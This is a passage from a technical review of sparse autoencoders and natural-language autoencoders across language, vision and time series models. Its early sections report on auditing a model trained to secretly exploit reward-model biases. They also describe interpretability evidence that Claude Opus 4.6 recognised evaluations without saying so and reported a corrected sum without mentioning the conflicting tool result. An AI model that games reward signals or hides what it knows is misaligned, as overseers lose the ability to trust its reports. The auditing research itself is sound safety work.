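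The verbalizer in an NLA is a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. A sparse autoencoder has less room for this error because its latents are simple functions of the activation. A latent's label may be wrong, but anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the latent fired. The verbalizer is also slow, since it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, after the initial training on summaries. However, an NLA might read information that the model stores in a nonlinear form, which a sparse autoencoder would miss.

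### Auditing the same model with both tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two methods on a model with the same kind of hidden objective as the one in Anthropic's auditing game. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, and further training taught it to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then investigated the model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if it found that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

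Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. Noqta (2026) reports a success rate of 12–15%, compared with less than 3% for the baselines. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help with any set of tools. They revealed latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connects these biases.

The researchers had trained both tools only on general text, without the invented study. But the NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study, while the sparse autoencoder had to learn its latents from scratch. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training text included the study. The result shows that NLAs are the better tool when an auditor lacks the relevant data, which is realistic, but it doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder could never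 represent the concept.

Plain text search was competitive with both. Agents that could search only the first-stage training data, which contained the invented study, often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The NLA didn't help them any further. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse because they spent their time searching that data.

### What laboratories used in 2026

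Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions showed that the model represented the user as "really" a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which only the prompt had been translated into English.

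They also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the description of any of 50 sampled tokens mentioned a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's written output never mentioned a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) also counted as showing awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. These percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

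These audits still used sparse dictionaries. In one case, a faulty tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA quickly suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. The researchers tested this mechanism and confirmed it by tracing influence between sparse latents, including one for numbers ending in 91 that was active before the tool returned its result. Anthropic also continued to develop dictionaries, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June includes work on sparse autoencoders that average over a whole turn of a conversation.

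Google DeepMind reported early in 2026 that its research on activation probes had informed misuse detectors running in Gemini. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope, a set of dictionaries that it presented as development tools. Goodfire once offered a public interface for steering Llama 3 with sparse latents, but has deprecated both the interface and its API, according to a February 2026 notice on the company's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Goodfire's researchers now argue for reading neurons directly.

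## Interpretable features reported in vision models

To name a latent in a vision model, someone has to decide what the pictures that activate it have in common, whereas the text that activates a latent in a language model, such as the word "Paris", already provides most of a name. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a latent that fires on pictures of dogs could stand for dogs in general, one breed or something the dogs are doing. A program can compare the pictures with a list of candidate words, but it will miss any concept that isn't on the list.

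### Whole images and patches

Researchers also have to decide which vectors to train on. A vision transformer holds one vector for each patch of the image, and usually one more for a class token, which gathers information about the whole image. A dictionary trained on class tokens describes each image with a single list of latents, while one trained on patch vectors gives a list for each patch, which shows where in the image each latent is active.

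Researchers can use these locations to draw heat maps. DINOv2, a model that Meta trained on images without labels or captions, divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. To map one latent, a researcher runs the autoencoder's encoder on all 256 patch vectors, puts the latent's 256 activations back in the grid and colours each patch by its value. In a photograph of a bird, a latent for beaks might have an activation of 4 on one patch, 1 on the patch beside it and 0 everywhere else. The largest value, 4, can serve as the latent's activation for the whole image.

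A heat map shows which patch vectors contain the feature, but the evidence for the feature may be elsewhere in the image, because attention moves information between patches in every block.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, the convolutional classifier with the cat and car neuron, also has an activation vector for each position in a grid. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained dictionaries on five of the network's early layers, using ten positions from each training image. Most positions show background and have small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often.

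The network's known curve neurons leave some orientations uncovered. Gorton drew artificial curves at many orientations and radii and measured how the sparse autoencoder latents responded. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at several of the uncovered orientations.

Olah and colleagues had also found a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The dictionary split it mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the double-curve latent was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more dictionaries with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation fell for the double-curve latent and rose for the single-curve latents, which supports Gorton's suspicion.

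Gorton calls this a very early report and relies on examples. In the two later layers, the dictionaries covered only one of several parallel branches, and further experiments showed that many features are spread over more than one branch. Gorton also didn't test whether later layers use the new curve detectors. According to Cammarata, later layers don't use the spread-out car feature in this network.

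### Every layer of a vision transformer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers all layers of DINOv2, of CLIP's image encoder, and of a third transformer trained to classify labelled images. CLIP is an OpenAI model whose image and text encoders are trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

The researchers rated 640 units per layer, a random mix of latents and neurons, without knowing which were which. Sixteen people from outside the field also gave ratings. Both groups found the latents clearly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. The middle layers scored lowest, partly because their latents stand for things that are hard to spot, such as the narrow space between two objects.

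They then labelled about 6,600 latents by hand. Early latents mostly respond to colours and lines, and later ones to objects and their parts. One latent in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies within a single patch. Another, a few layers later, fires on the foreheads of many kinds of animal. Early latents had looked uninterpretable to people who saw only whole images, but became much clearer when the display also showed the most active patch.

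The second layer of the classifier contains curve detectors that together cover all angles. Similar detectors appear in both convolutional networks and transformers, despite their very different architectures, which suggests that curves are useful for any image model to detect. Other latents fire on particular rows, columns or patches regardless of what the image shows.

To test whether the models use these latents, the researchers kept the most important ones in each layer, set the rest to their median values and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct class remained. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, latents preserved 82–94% of this preference, depending on the model, compared with 32–61% for neurons. Like the language circuits that Marks and colleagues traced, the latent circuits include nodes for reconstruction errors, so some of this performance may depend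 on parts that nobody has interpreted.

### Archetypal autoencoders and DINOv2

In ordinary training, a decoder direction can end up far from any activation the model produces. Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and other researchers introduced in 2025 to make dictionaries more stable, prevent this by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the only activations were (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), every direction would have to lie in the triangle with those corners, so (1, 2) would be allowed but (4, 4) and (−1, 2) would not.

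Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used this design to train a dictionary of 32,000 latents on DINOv2. Averaging over every activation from 1.4 million images would be impractical, so they first grouped the activations into 128,000 clusters and made each direction an average of the cluster centres. With eight latents active per vector, the dictionary explained more than 88% of the variance.

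Every training run uses the same fixed points, which limits how much two runs can differ. But both runs can still learn the same direction that mixes features. In the earlier example with pets, every dog has the vector (1, 1, 0) and every cat has (1, 0, 1). Any weighted average of these vectors includes some dog or some cat, so none gives the pure pet direction (1, 0, 0). The halfway point, (1, 0.5, 0.5), points the same way as the hedged latent that an ordinary narrow dictionary would learn.

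Fel and colleagues then asked which latents matter for three tasks that people use DINOv2 for. In each task, a linear probe predicts the answer from the activations. The dot product of a latent's direction with the probe's weights is the amount that one unit of the latent adds to the probe's output. Fel and colleagues multiplied this by the latent's average activation to get its importance.

Fel and colleagues found that for classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important latents fires everywhere in the image except on the animal. It stops firing when they mask the animal, so it isn't a background detector. They call these latents "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as meaning that the object is in the image but not in the patch where the latent fires. Someone who saw only the heat map would wrongly conclude that the model recognises rabbits by the grass around them.

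In segmentation, which assigns each pixel to an object or surface, all of the top 50 latents fire along the borders of objects. For depth estimation, the researchers removed particular cues from images, for example by blurring out shadows, and grouped the latents by how they reacted. One group depends on converging lines, another on shadows and a third on changes in fine detail. DINOv2 had learned these cues from flat images, without any information about distance.

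Hundreds of latents activate only on the registers, four extra tokens that don't correspond to any image patch. These latents respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. A heat map of the image would not show them, because their activations have no location in it.

### Doubts about the linear picture

Fel and colleagues started by assuming the linear representation hypothesis but came to doubt that it was enough. Three latents fire across the whole dataset and encode whether a patch is at the left, right or bottom of the image, so the code is not entirely sparse. Some pairs of directions are nearly opposite and represent opposite properties, such as white and black shirts. Many other directions overlap more than random ones would, although a strict form of the hypothesis predicts little overlap. Some of that overlap may come from the archetypal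 constraint, which makes each direction an average of real activations, so the directions can't spread out as freely as unconstrained ones.

They propose that each patch vector is instead a sum of weighted averages, an idea based on how attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of its input vectors, with weights that add up to 1. If a head reads only "brown" at (2, 0) and "white" at (0, 2), its output lies on the line between them. With 70% of the weight on brown, the output is (1.4, 0.6). The model then adds up the outputs of its heads, so a patch vector might be the sum of an average of animals that is mostly rabbit, an average of colours that is mostly brown and an average of textures that is mostly fluffy.

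If brown is a direction, steering can always add more of it. If it is a point, steering towards it makes the patch browner only until the activation gets there, and a stronger push moves the activation into a region where the model has no real activations. That would help explain why extreme clamping produces nonsense, though other explanations are possible.

The evidence so far is modest, and Fel and colleagues describe it as compatible with their hypothesis rather than proof of it. In one test, weighted averages of ten points per image reconstructed the patches about as well as the sparse autoencoder did. But those ten points came from the image itself, while the autoencoder has to use one dictionary for all images.

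### CLIP and the monosemanticity score

Vision researchers most often train sparse autoencoders on CLIP, partly because many systems that answer questions about pictures use its image encoder. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses a Matryoshka design because of the drawbacks of the L1 penalty and TopK. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) compares Matryoshka with BatchTopK and proposes a way to score single latents without naming them.

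Their monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. A separate image model, DINOv2, turns each image into a vector, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images n and m. The latent's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, giving aₙ for image n. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by the activations:

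MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Suppose a latent has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two parrots and 0.1 on a ruler. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler. The pair of parrots gets a weight of 0.8, the other two pairs get 0.1 and 0.08, and the score is 0.75. If the latent fired on the ruler at full strength, the score would drop to 0.35. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Any latent that fires on few images would then score close to 0, which doesn't fit the scores near 1 that the paper reports.

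To check the score against human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 most activating images for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on the same thing. The majority answer matched the score in 79% of 1,000 questions. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by at most 0.1 and 94% when they differed by at least 0.8. The question is close to the definition of the score, so the study shows that DINOv2's measure of similarity resembles people's judgments. It doesn't show that people could name the latents or predict where they fire. A latent for an abstract idea such as danger could also score badly because the images that show it look different from each other.

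The best neuron in each CLIP layer scored 0.01, whereas the best latents scored between 0.57 and 1. Comparing only the best units favours large dictionaries, which have more chances to produce a high score. But even in a dictionary with no more latents than the layer has neurons, about 90% of the latents scored higher than the neurons. Scores rose overall until the dictionary was four times as wide as the layer, then fell, although the number of high-scoring latents continued to grow. Allowing fewer active latents also raised the scores but reduced accuracy. With one active latent per image, the dictionary explained 31% of the variance, compared with 67% with 20.

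*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks of CLIP dictionaries. When other researchers trained one on both image and text vectors, most latents fired for only one kind of input, even though CLIP is meant to connect the two. Replacing activations with their reconstructions also lowers accuracy. In the example tested in the paper, ImageNet classification accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5%.

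Qin and colleagues instead build sparsity into CLIP's own training by adding a ReLU and increasing the output to 55,296 numbers. Fewer than 1% of these are active for a given input. The sparse model averaged 75.6% accuracy on six classification tests, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP model trained on the same data, but it was slightly worse at matching pictures with captions. This approach requires training a new model, so it can't be used to explain an existing one.

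### Making a model see a pencil

Pach and colleagues also used CLIP latents to steer LLaVA, in which a language model takes patch vectors from CLIP's image encoder as input. They gave LLaVA a blank white image, asked for a short love poem, and set a pencil latent to increasing values in every patch. The poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned nothing else. When they set a knife latent to negative values, LLaVA left the knives out of its description of a cutting board but still mentioned the strawberries.

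To test steering systematically, they fixed each of 1,000 latents in turn at 100 and asked LLaVA to say in exactly one word what the white image showed. They then used CLIP to measure how similar the answer was to the images that most activate the latent. The average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259 with steering. The correct name for a picture scores about 0.283 and a random name about 0.185, so the steered answers scored roughly three-quarters of the way from random to correct. They ran no control with random pushes of the same size, though these would be unlikely to produce the right word for each latent.

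In an image generator, researchers can see a latent's effect directly in the picture. In 2024, Surkov and other researchers trained dictionaries on different blocks of SDXL Turbo, which generates images from text prompts. They found that the latents of one block mainly affected composition, those of another added local detail, and those of a third changed colour, lighting and style.

### How much of the image a latent depends on

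A latent labelled "dog" might respond to a patch of fur or to the whole animal. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) measure this difference without interpreting the latent. They take the five images that activate a latent most and crop each twice, shifting the second crop one patch to the right and one down. Nearly all the patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but at a different position and with slightly different surroundings.

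They then compare the latent's heat maps for the shared patches by measuring the average distance that activation would have to move to turn one map into the other, divided by the diagonal of the shared grid. In the smallest CLIP model they tested, the shared grid is 13 by 13 patches, with a diagonal of 18.4. A latent whose activation stays on the same fur scores 0. If all of its activation moves five patches to one side, it scores 5 / 18.4 = 0.27. For this model, Ro and colleagues call a latent local if it scores up to 0.14 and global if it scores higher.

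Between 15% and 32% of the latents were global, depending on the model. These latents fire mostly on a few patches with unusually long vectors, often in plain background areas. Earlier research suggested that vision transformers use such patches to store information about the whole image. The bright spots in a global latent's heat map are therefore a poor guide to what is in those parts of the image.

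Ro and colleagues subtracted each group's contribution from the patch vectors and trained new linear probes on what was left. The table gives accuracy for classification and the average overlap between predicted and true regions for segmentation.

| Model and latents removed | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest CLIP, none | 74.8% | 25.9% |
| Smallest CLIP, local | 64.9% | 11.7% |
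| Smallest CLIP, global | 75.5% | 26.0% |
| Large high-resolution CLIP, none | 80.7% | 24.9% |
| Large high-resolution CLIP, local | 82.9% | 15.5% |
| Large high-resolution CLIP, global | 82.1% | 24.0% |

Segmentation clearly needs the local latents, as expected for a task about exact outlines. But the local group is also two to six times larger than the global one, so some of the drop in performance may come from removing more latents. The classification results are harder to interpret because removing either group improved performance in the larger model. Since each probe is trained from scratch on the altered vectors, the results show which information is still easy to decode, not which latents CLIP relies on.

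### One dictionary for several models

Dictionaries trained separately on DINOv2 and CLIP share no latents, even if both models represent buses. Universal autoencoders (Thasarathan et al., 2025) learn one set of latents for several vision models. Each training step encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model into the shared latents, from which a separate decoder for each model is trained to reconstruct that model's activations for the same image. A latent that represents buses in DINOv2 is therefore useful only if it also helps reconstruct CLIP's representation of the bus.

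Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) object in *SPARC* that nothing forces two models to activate the same latents for the same image. Their method adds up the models' scores for each latent before selecting which ones to keep. Suppose latent A scores 3 from DINOv2 and 1 from CLIP, latent B scores 2 and 5, and only one latent may be active. If each model's scores were used separately, DINOv2 would use A and CLIP would use B. The totals are 4 for A and 7 for B, so both models use B. SPARC also trains each model's latents to reconstruct the other models' activations.

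In SPARC, 84% of latents were active for all three of DINOv2, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder, compared with 45% in a Universal autoencoder. SPARC also scored 0.80 on a measure of whether a latent stands for the same concepts in each model, where 1 is complete overlap, while the Universal autoencoder scored 0.22. Both comparisons come from the SPARC paper itself, and some of the overlap results from the method, because CLIP's scores help determine which latents are used for DINOv2. High overlap therefore shows that one dictionary can describe several models, but it is weaker evidence that the models learned the same features independently.

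### Borrowing labels from a language dictionary

Kravets and colleagues reuse a text dictionary whose latents are already labeled, so they do not have to name visual latents. In systems like LLaVA, a small trained layer, the projector, converts patch vectors into vectors that the language model can read. They left the image encoder and the language model unchanged and trained the projector with an additional loss, which is the error when a text dictionary such as Gemma Scope reconstructs the image vectors inside the language model. The projector learns to produce vectors that the text latents can describe, so the existing label of an active latent becomes a label for the patch.

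To test the labels, a language model judged whether at least one label from the three most active latents in each layer described something in the picture. With DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, at least one label matched about three times as often as with an ordinary projector. The test is lenient because two of the three labels can be wrong.

When a label named an object in the picture, the most active patch lay within the object's bounding box in 93% of cases with DINOv2 but only 20% with CLIP. CLIP learns to match whole images with captions, so its training does little to keep information about an object at the object's own position.

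The steering test used 100 photographs. The researchers subtracted a text latent's direction from the patches that showed an object, or added the direction for a different object. A language model then scored the new description 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but the description also mentioned things that weren't in the picture, and 2 if it worked without that error.

| Method and image encoder | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
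|---|---|---|
| Text dictionary, new projector, DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Text dictionary, ordinary projector, DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Text dictionary, new projector, CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Text dictionary, ordinary projector, CLIP | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Image dictionary of Pach and colleagues, CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| Image dictionary trained on patches, CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |

Kravets and colleagues report gains of 35% and 47% over the best image dictionaries, but those dictionaries used CLIP and the system that beat them used DINOv2. With CLIP, the new projector did worse than both image dictionaries and slightly worse than an ordinary projector. The method seems to need an encoder that keeps local information, and nobody has yet compared it with an image dictionary for DINOv2.

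Even clean edits have odd effects. When the researchers removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person sitting there instead. The labels also apply to a system whose projector was trained to suit the text dictionary, so they show that visual information can take this form but not that the original system represented it that way.

### Scoring latents through captions

In September 2026 Chiaburu and colleagues adapted simulation scoring, which needs text that a language model can read, to images by using captions. They split each image into a 4-by-4 grid, and a captioning model described the textures, shapes and colours in each cell. The rest of the method is the same as for text, with captions in place of tokens. A language model from Google's Gemma family described a latent based on five of the images that activated it most strongly, then predicted its activation in each cell of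 ten other images.

They applied this to all 27 combinations of three kinds of autoencoder, three image encoders and three image datasets. The reconstructions explained between 89% and 99% of the variance, but no combination had an average score above 0.5.

| Autoencoder | Share of latents active per patch | Caption-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 50% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.02–0.16 |
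| Matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time | 0.8% | 0.28–0.43 |

Half of the standard autoencoder's latents were active on every patch, so it was hardly sparse. Its directions may also have barely moved from their random starting values. For each encoder, the largest overlap between any two directions was identical to four decimal places on all three image datasets, which would be unlikely if training had shaped them. The TopK dictionary was also far denser than those in most other studies. Only the matching pursuit dictionary was sparse in the usual sense, and it had the best scores overall. The low scores for the other two are therefore weak evidence of how interpretable a properly sparse dictionary would be.

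A low score could come from the latent, from either step of the language model's work, or from the captions. DINOv2 has 16 patches in each cell of the grid, so one caption has to cover all of them. The captioning model was asked about textures, shapes and colours, so it might describe a beak as a pointed yellow shape. Shuffling the captions lowered the average score in one setting from 0.35 to about zero, so they do carry useful information.

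Chiaburu and colleagues also gave the task to people. Across 14 images, the model's scores correlated at 0.62 with the human ones (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The images came from only two latents, one for branches and one for water, both from matching pursuit dictionaries. The model did better than the average participant on both. This is encouraging for the method, but two latents with such concrete meanings can't show that the score works for a whole dictionary.

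Across the 27 combinations, only three pairs of the usual quality measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of these correlations were in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected. For example, sparser dictionaries had more overlap between directions. The caption-based score and the monosemanticity score were not closely related to each other or to any other measure.

The monosemanticity scores were also very low, between 0.0004 and 0.11, whereas Pach and colleagues reported roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for similar dictionaries. Chiaburu and colleagues trained on patches rather than whole images, which may account for part of the gap. The formula as printed would also give very low values, especially for sparse dictionaries, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

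### Testing latents against annotated concepts

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used image collections in which people had already labeled concepts. One has labels for 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped belly, and another has labels for objects in everyday scenes, such as cars and umbrellas. For each concept, they looked for a latent, or a combination of up to three, that fires on the same images. They scored the match with F1, which combines precision and recall. If 100 images show a striped belly and a latent fires on 80 images, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67.

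Groups of latents matched the concepts better than single latents did, as expected if training splits concepts. But every dictionary trained on CLIP did much worse on the bird attributes than linear probes trained on the same vectors. CLIP therefore encodes many attributes that the dictionaries don't isolate, even in small groups of latents. Matches were better for everyday scenes, where the concepts are fewer and easier to tell apart.

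A latent can match a concept by accident, for instance by detecting the water around a species of duck. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird while keeping its pose and background, or to remove one object from a scene. They discarded failed edits by hand. If a belly changes from solid to striped, the latents for stripes should switch on and those for a solid belly should switch off. If the first happens in 60% of image pairs and the second in 50%, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 out of 2.

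For TopK dictionaries on the bird images, the matches improved as the dictionary grew from 128 to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more latents that happen to fire on the right images, but fewer of them follow the attribute itself. On everyday scenes, the response also declined in the largest dictionaries for three of the four designs. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, though their largest dictionary had 4,096 latents, an eighth as many as the DINOv2 dictionary.

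Klotz and colleagues also ran each measure on an untrained autoencoder and on random activations. The response to edits fell almost to zero, and the matches with annotations became clearly worse, but the monosemanticity score hardly changed. Pach and colleagues designed this score for single latents, whereas Klotz and colleagues averaged it over all of them. A high average evidently doesn't show that training has found anything. Annotations are limited because they cover only the concepts that someone thought to mark. A latent that matches none of the 312 bird attributes may be meaningless, or it may represent something about birds that isn't on the list.

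## What a concept in a time series model would be

Most time series foundation models forecast the next values of a series, such as a shop's daily sales, from its past values, even if the series was not in their training data. Many are transformers, so a researcher can train a sparse autoencoder on the activation vectors from any layer in the usual way. It is less clear what the latents would stand for. In language, a latent can be labeled with a word or phrase that people already use, but people have no ready-made set of labels for the ups and downs of electricity demand.

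### Two ways of making tokens

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, so the measurements first have to become vectors. Amazon's *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) treats numbers like words. It uses an existing language model architecture, T5, and changes almost nothing but the vocabulary. It divides each value by s, the average absolute value of the history, and assigns the result to one of 4,094 equal bins between −15 and 15. Two special tokens, one for padding and missing values and one for the end of the series, bring the vocabulary to 4,096. The model predicts a probability for each bin, and the program samples from these, converts the bins back into numbers and multiplies by s. The training loss treats the bins as unrelated labels, so the model has to learn from the data that bin 2184 is next to bin 2185.

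Patch models, such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's later Chronos-2, cut the series into short segments instead of using bins, much as a vision transformer cuts up an image, and turn each segment into one vector. Chronos-2 first subtracts the mean of the history and divides by its standard deviation (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, *Chronos-2*, 2025). It then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which hardly changes small values but compresses large ones, so that 10 becomes 3.0. A small network receives the scaled values of a patch, the time index of each value, and a 1 or 0 for whether each value was observed. *Chronos-2* (2026), a later paper on the model, gives the patch length as 16, so the network takes in 48 numbers for each vector it produces.

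Suppose the history is four hourly readings of electricity demand: 10, 12, 14 and 12 kilowatts. To keep the example short, this patch has four values instead of 16.

| | Chronos | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract | nothing | 12 (the mean) |
| Divide by | 12 (the average absolute value) | 1.41 (the standard deviation) |
| Scaled values | 0.83, 1, 1.17, 1 | −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0 |
| Next step | bins 2161, 2184, 2207, 2184 | inverse hyperbolic sine: −1.15, 0, 1.15, 0 |
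| Vectors | four, one per reading | one for the whole patch |

Multiplying every reading by ten would not change the input to either model. Adding 1,000 kilowatts to every reading would not change the input to Chronos-2 either, but Chronos would lose the pattern, because s would be 1,012, each bin would be about 7.4 kilowatts wide, and all four readings would fall into bin 2184. Rare spikes cause the opposite problem by making s too small. In a series that is 1 at every twentieth step and 0 otherwise, s is 0.05, so the largest value Chronos can represent is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75, which is below the spikes' value of 1.

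A dictionary can't recover information that normalisation has removed, so in either model a latent could represent demand that is high compared with the recent past, but not demand above 1,000 kilowatts.

### Candidate concepts

*On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (Pandey, Neog and Jajoo, 2025) and *Dynamical Parameters* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) are probing studies that define temporal concepts by the formulas that generate them. The definitions below are slightly simplified versions of theirs, where xₜ is the value at time t and εₜ is random noise.

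| Concept | A series that has it | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | xₜ = b + St + εₜ | the slope S |
| Level shift | xₜ = b + εₜ before time τ, and b + Δ + εₜ from then on | the size Δ |
| Seasonality, as a wave | xₜ = b + A sin(2πt/P + φ) + εₜ | the period P, amplitude A and phase φ |
| Seasonality, as dependence | xₜ = μ + ρ(xₜ₋ₚ − μ) + εₜ | the strength ρ |
| Volatility | xₜ = b + εₜ, where the noise has standard deviation σ | σ |
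| Change point | any of these, with S, b, ρ or σ changing at time τ | the time τ |

The wave repeats at full size forever, while the other kind of seasonality fades. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the period is 24 hours. If demand is 10 above average at noon today, expected demand is 8 above average at noon tomorrow and 6.4 above at noon the day after.

All these concepts extend over time. A trend takes more than one reading to show, whereas a single token can be the whole word "Paris". Even a patch of 16 hourly readings is too short to contain a full daily cycle. The model has to combine information from several positions to represent the concept, and it isn't obvious which position's vector should hold it.

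Time series concepts such as slope and volatility also come in degrees. Most texts contain no French, whereas every noisy series has some volatility and nearly every series has some slope. Since latent activations can't be negative, a dictionary would need at least two latents for slope, one for rising and one for falling. The phase of a cycle lies on a circle, as the days of the week do in language models, so it needs two coordinates.

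Concepts also depend on scale. If a noiseless series jumps up exactly halfway through, standardisation makes it −1 in the first half and 1 in the second, whether the jump was 5 or 500. If there is noise, standardisation preserves the size of the jump relative to the noise, which is how Yang and colleagues measure it. The length of the window also matters, since a rise that looks like a trend in a six-hour window may be recognisable as part of a daily cycle in a week-long one.

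There is also no agreed vocabulary. Pandey and colleagues use "level shift" for what *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) calls a "mean shift". In *Towards Interpretable Time Series Foundation Models*, Boileau, Helluy and colleagues (2025) had a large vision-language model describe plots of artificial series. Its descriptions of the trend agreed with computed ones in 93% of cases, and the disagreements were mostly reasonable, because the same noisy series can fairly be described as "increasing" or as having "no clear trend". Anyone who uses a language model to label latents in a forecasting model will face the same ambiguity.

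A large advantage of time series is that researchers can generate them from known parameters. They can produce two series with the same noise, one with a slightly steeper slope, and know what the correct forecasts should be. They can't change one property of a paragraph by a set amount and leave everything else in it unchanged. Synthetic series aren't new to these models either, since they made up about a tenth of the series sampled to train Chronos. But tests on synthetic series cover only concepts that someone can write a formula for, just as tests on annotated bird photographs cover only the annotated attributes.

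### Reading concepts with linear probes

The case for using sparse autoencoders on these models is an analogy with language, and it has three premises:

1. A linear probe can read temporal concepts from the activations.
2. Only a few of the many possible concepts are present in any one activation vector.
3. The model's forecasts depend on the directions that represent them.

Sparsity looks like the most doubtful assumption for time series, because slope and volatility are almost always present. Testing it requires a dictionary, and researchers have now trained some on Chronos and on PatchTST, a patch-based forecaster. Testing whether a concept can be read out linearly requires only probes.

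Pandey and colleagues tested seven concepts in Chronos and MOMENT, a patch model trained to fill in missing segments. They averaged each layer's vectors over the whole series and trained a linear probe to predict the parameter used to generate the series. Trend slope, level shifts and the dependence of each value on the previous one were easy to predict, usually by the second layer. Changes in variance became easier to predict in deeper layers. Wave frequencies were the hardest, especially when the researchers had stretched and squeezed the time axis.

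This order may arise because the slope of a fitted line is a weighted sum of the values, with negative weights for early values and positive ones for late values, so a linear probe could read it from the raw series. Frequency is not such a sum, so the model has to transform the series nonlinearly before a linear probe can find it. Pandey and colleagues report no probe on the raw input, so a low error for trend may only mean that the model preserved the information.

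They also found that the vector for a combination of two concepts was close to the sum of the two separate vectors, with cosine similarities near 1 in most layers. Additive features would produce high cosine similarities, but so would any vectors that share a large common component. According to their abstract, probes trained on single concepts did worse on combinations.

Yang and colleagues add the missing control and cover more recent models. In September 2026 they tested nine models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM 3, with between 0.8 million and 453 million parameters. They divided each probe's correlation with the true parameter by that of a reference estimate made with the formula and all its other parameters known. A score of 1 means the probe does as well as the reference estimate.

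The median score across the 63 combinations of seven formulas and nine models was 0.98. Trend was as easy to read from the raw series as from the activations. The rate at which an oscillation dies down was not linearly readable from the raw series, but probes recovered it almost perfectly from the activations of most models, so the networks had made it linearly readable. The frequency of an oscillation scored only 0.49–0.80, and in seven models it was most readable beyond the middle layer. Seasonal dependence scored 0.63–0.93. So the first premise holds for many simple concepts, but least well for periodic ones, which matter a great deal in forecasting.

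These concepts all come from formulas. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (Mavani, Atri and Ji, October 2026) probed for labels attached to real data. The model, Toto, forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as request latency and disk usage. The paper compared the probes with classifiers trained on the raw series and with probes on a copy of Toto with random weights. The scores are F1, averaged over the classes.

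| Label | Toto | Best classifier on raw series | Toto with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the system takes a reading | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Type of metric | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Domain, such as database or infrastructure | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Number of series recorded together | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

Toto evidently learned something about sampling frequency and metric type during training. The comparison with the raw-series classifiers somewhat favours Toto, because they learned from only 500 series, while Toto was pretrained on a large collection. A good probe score for the domain would have been misleading on its own, because a classifier on the raw series does equally well.

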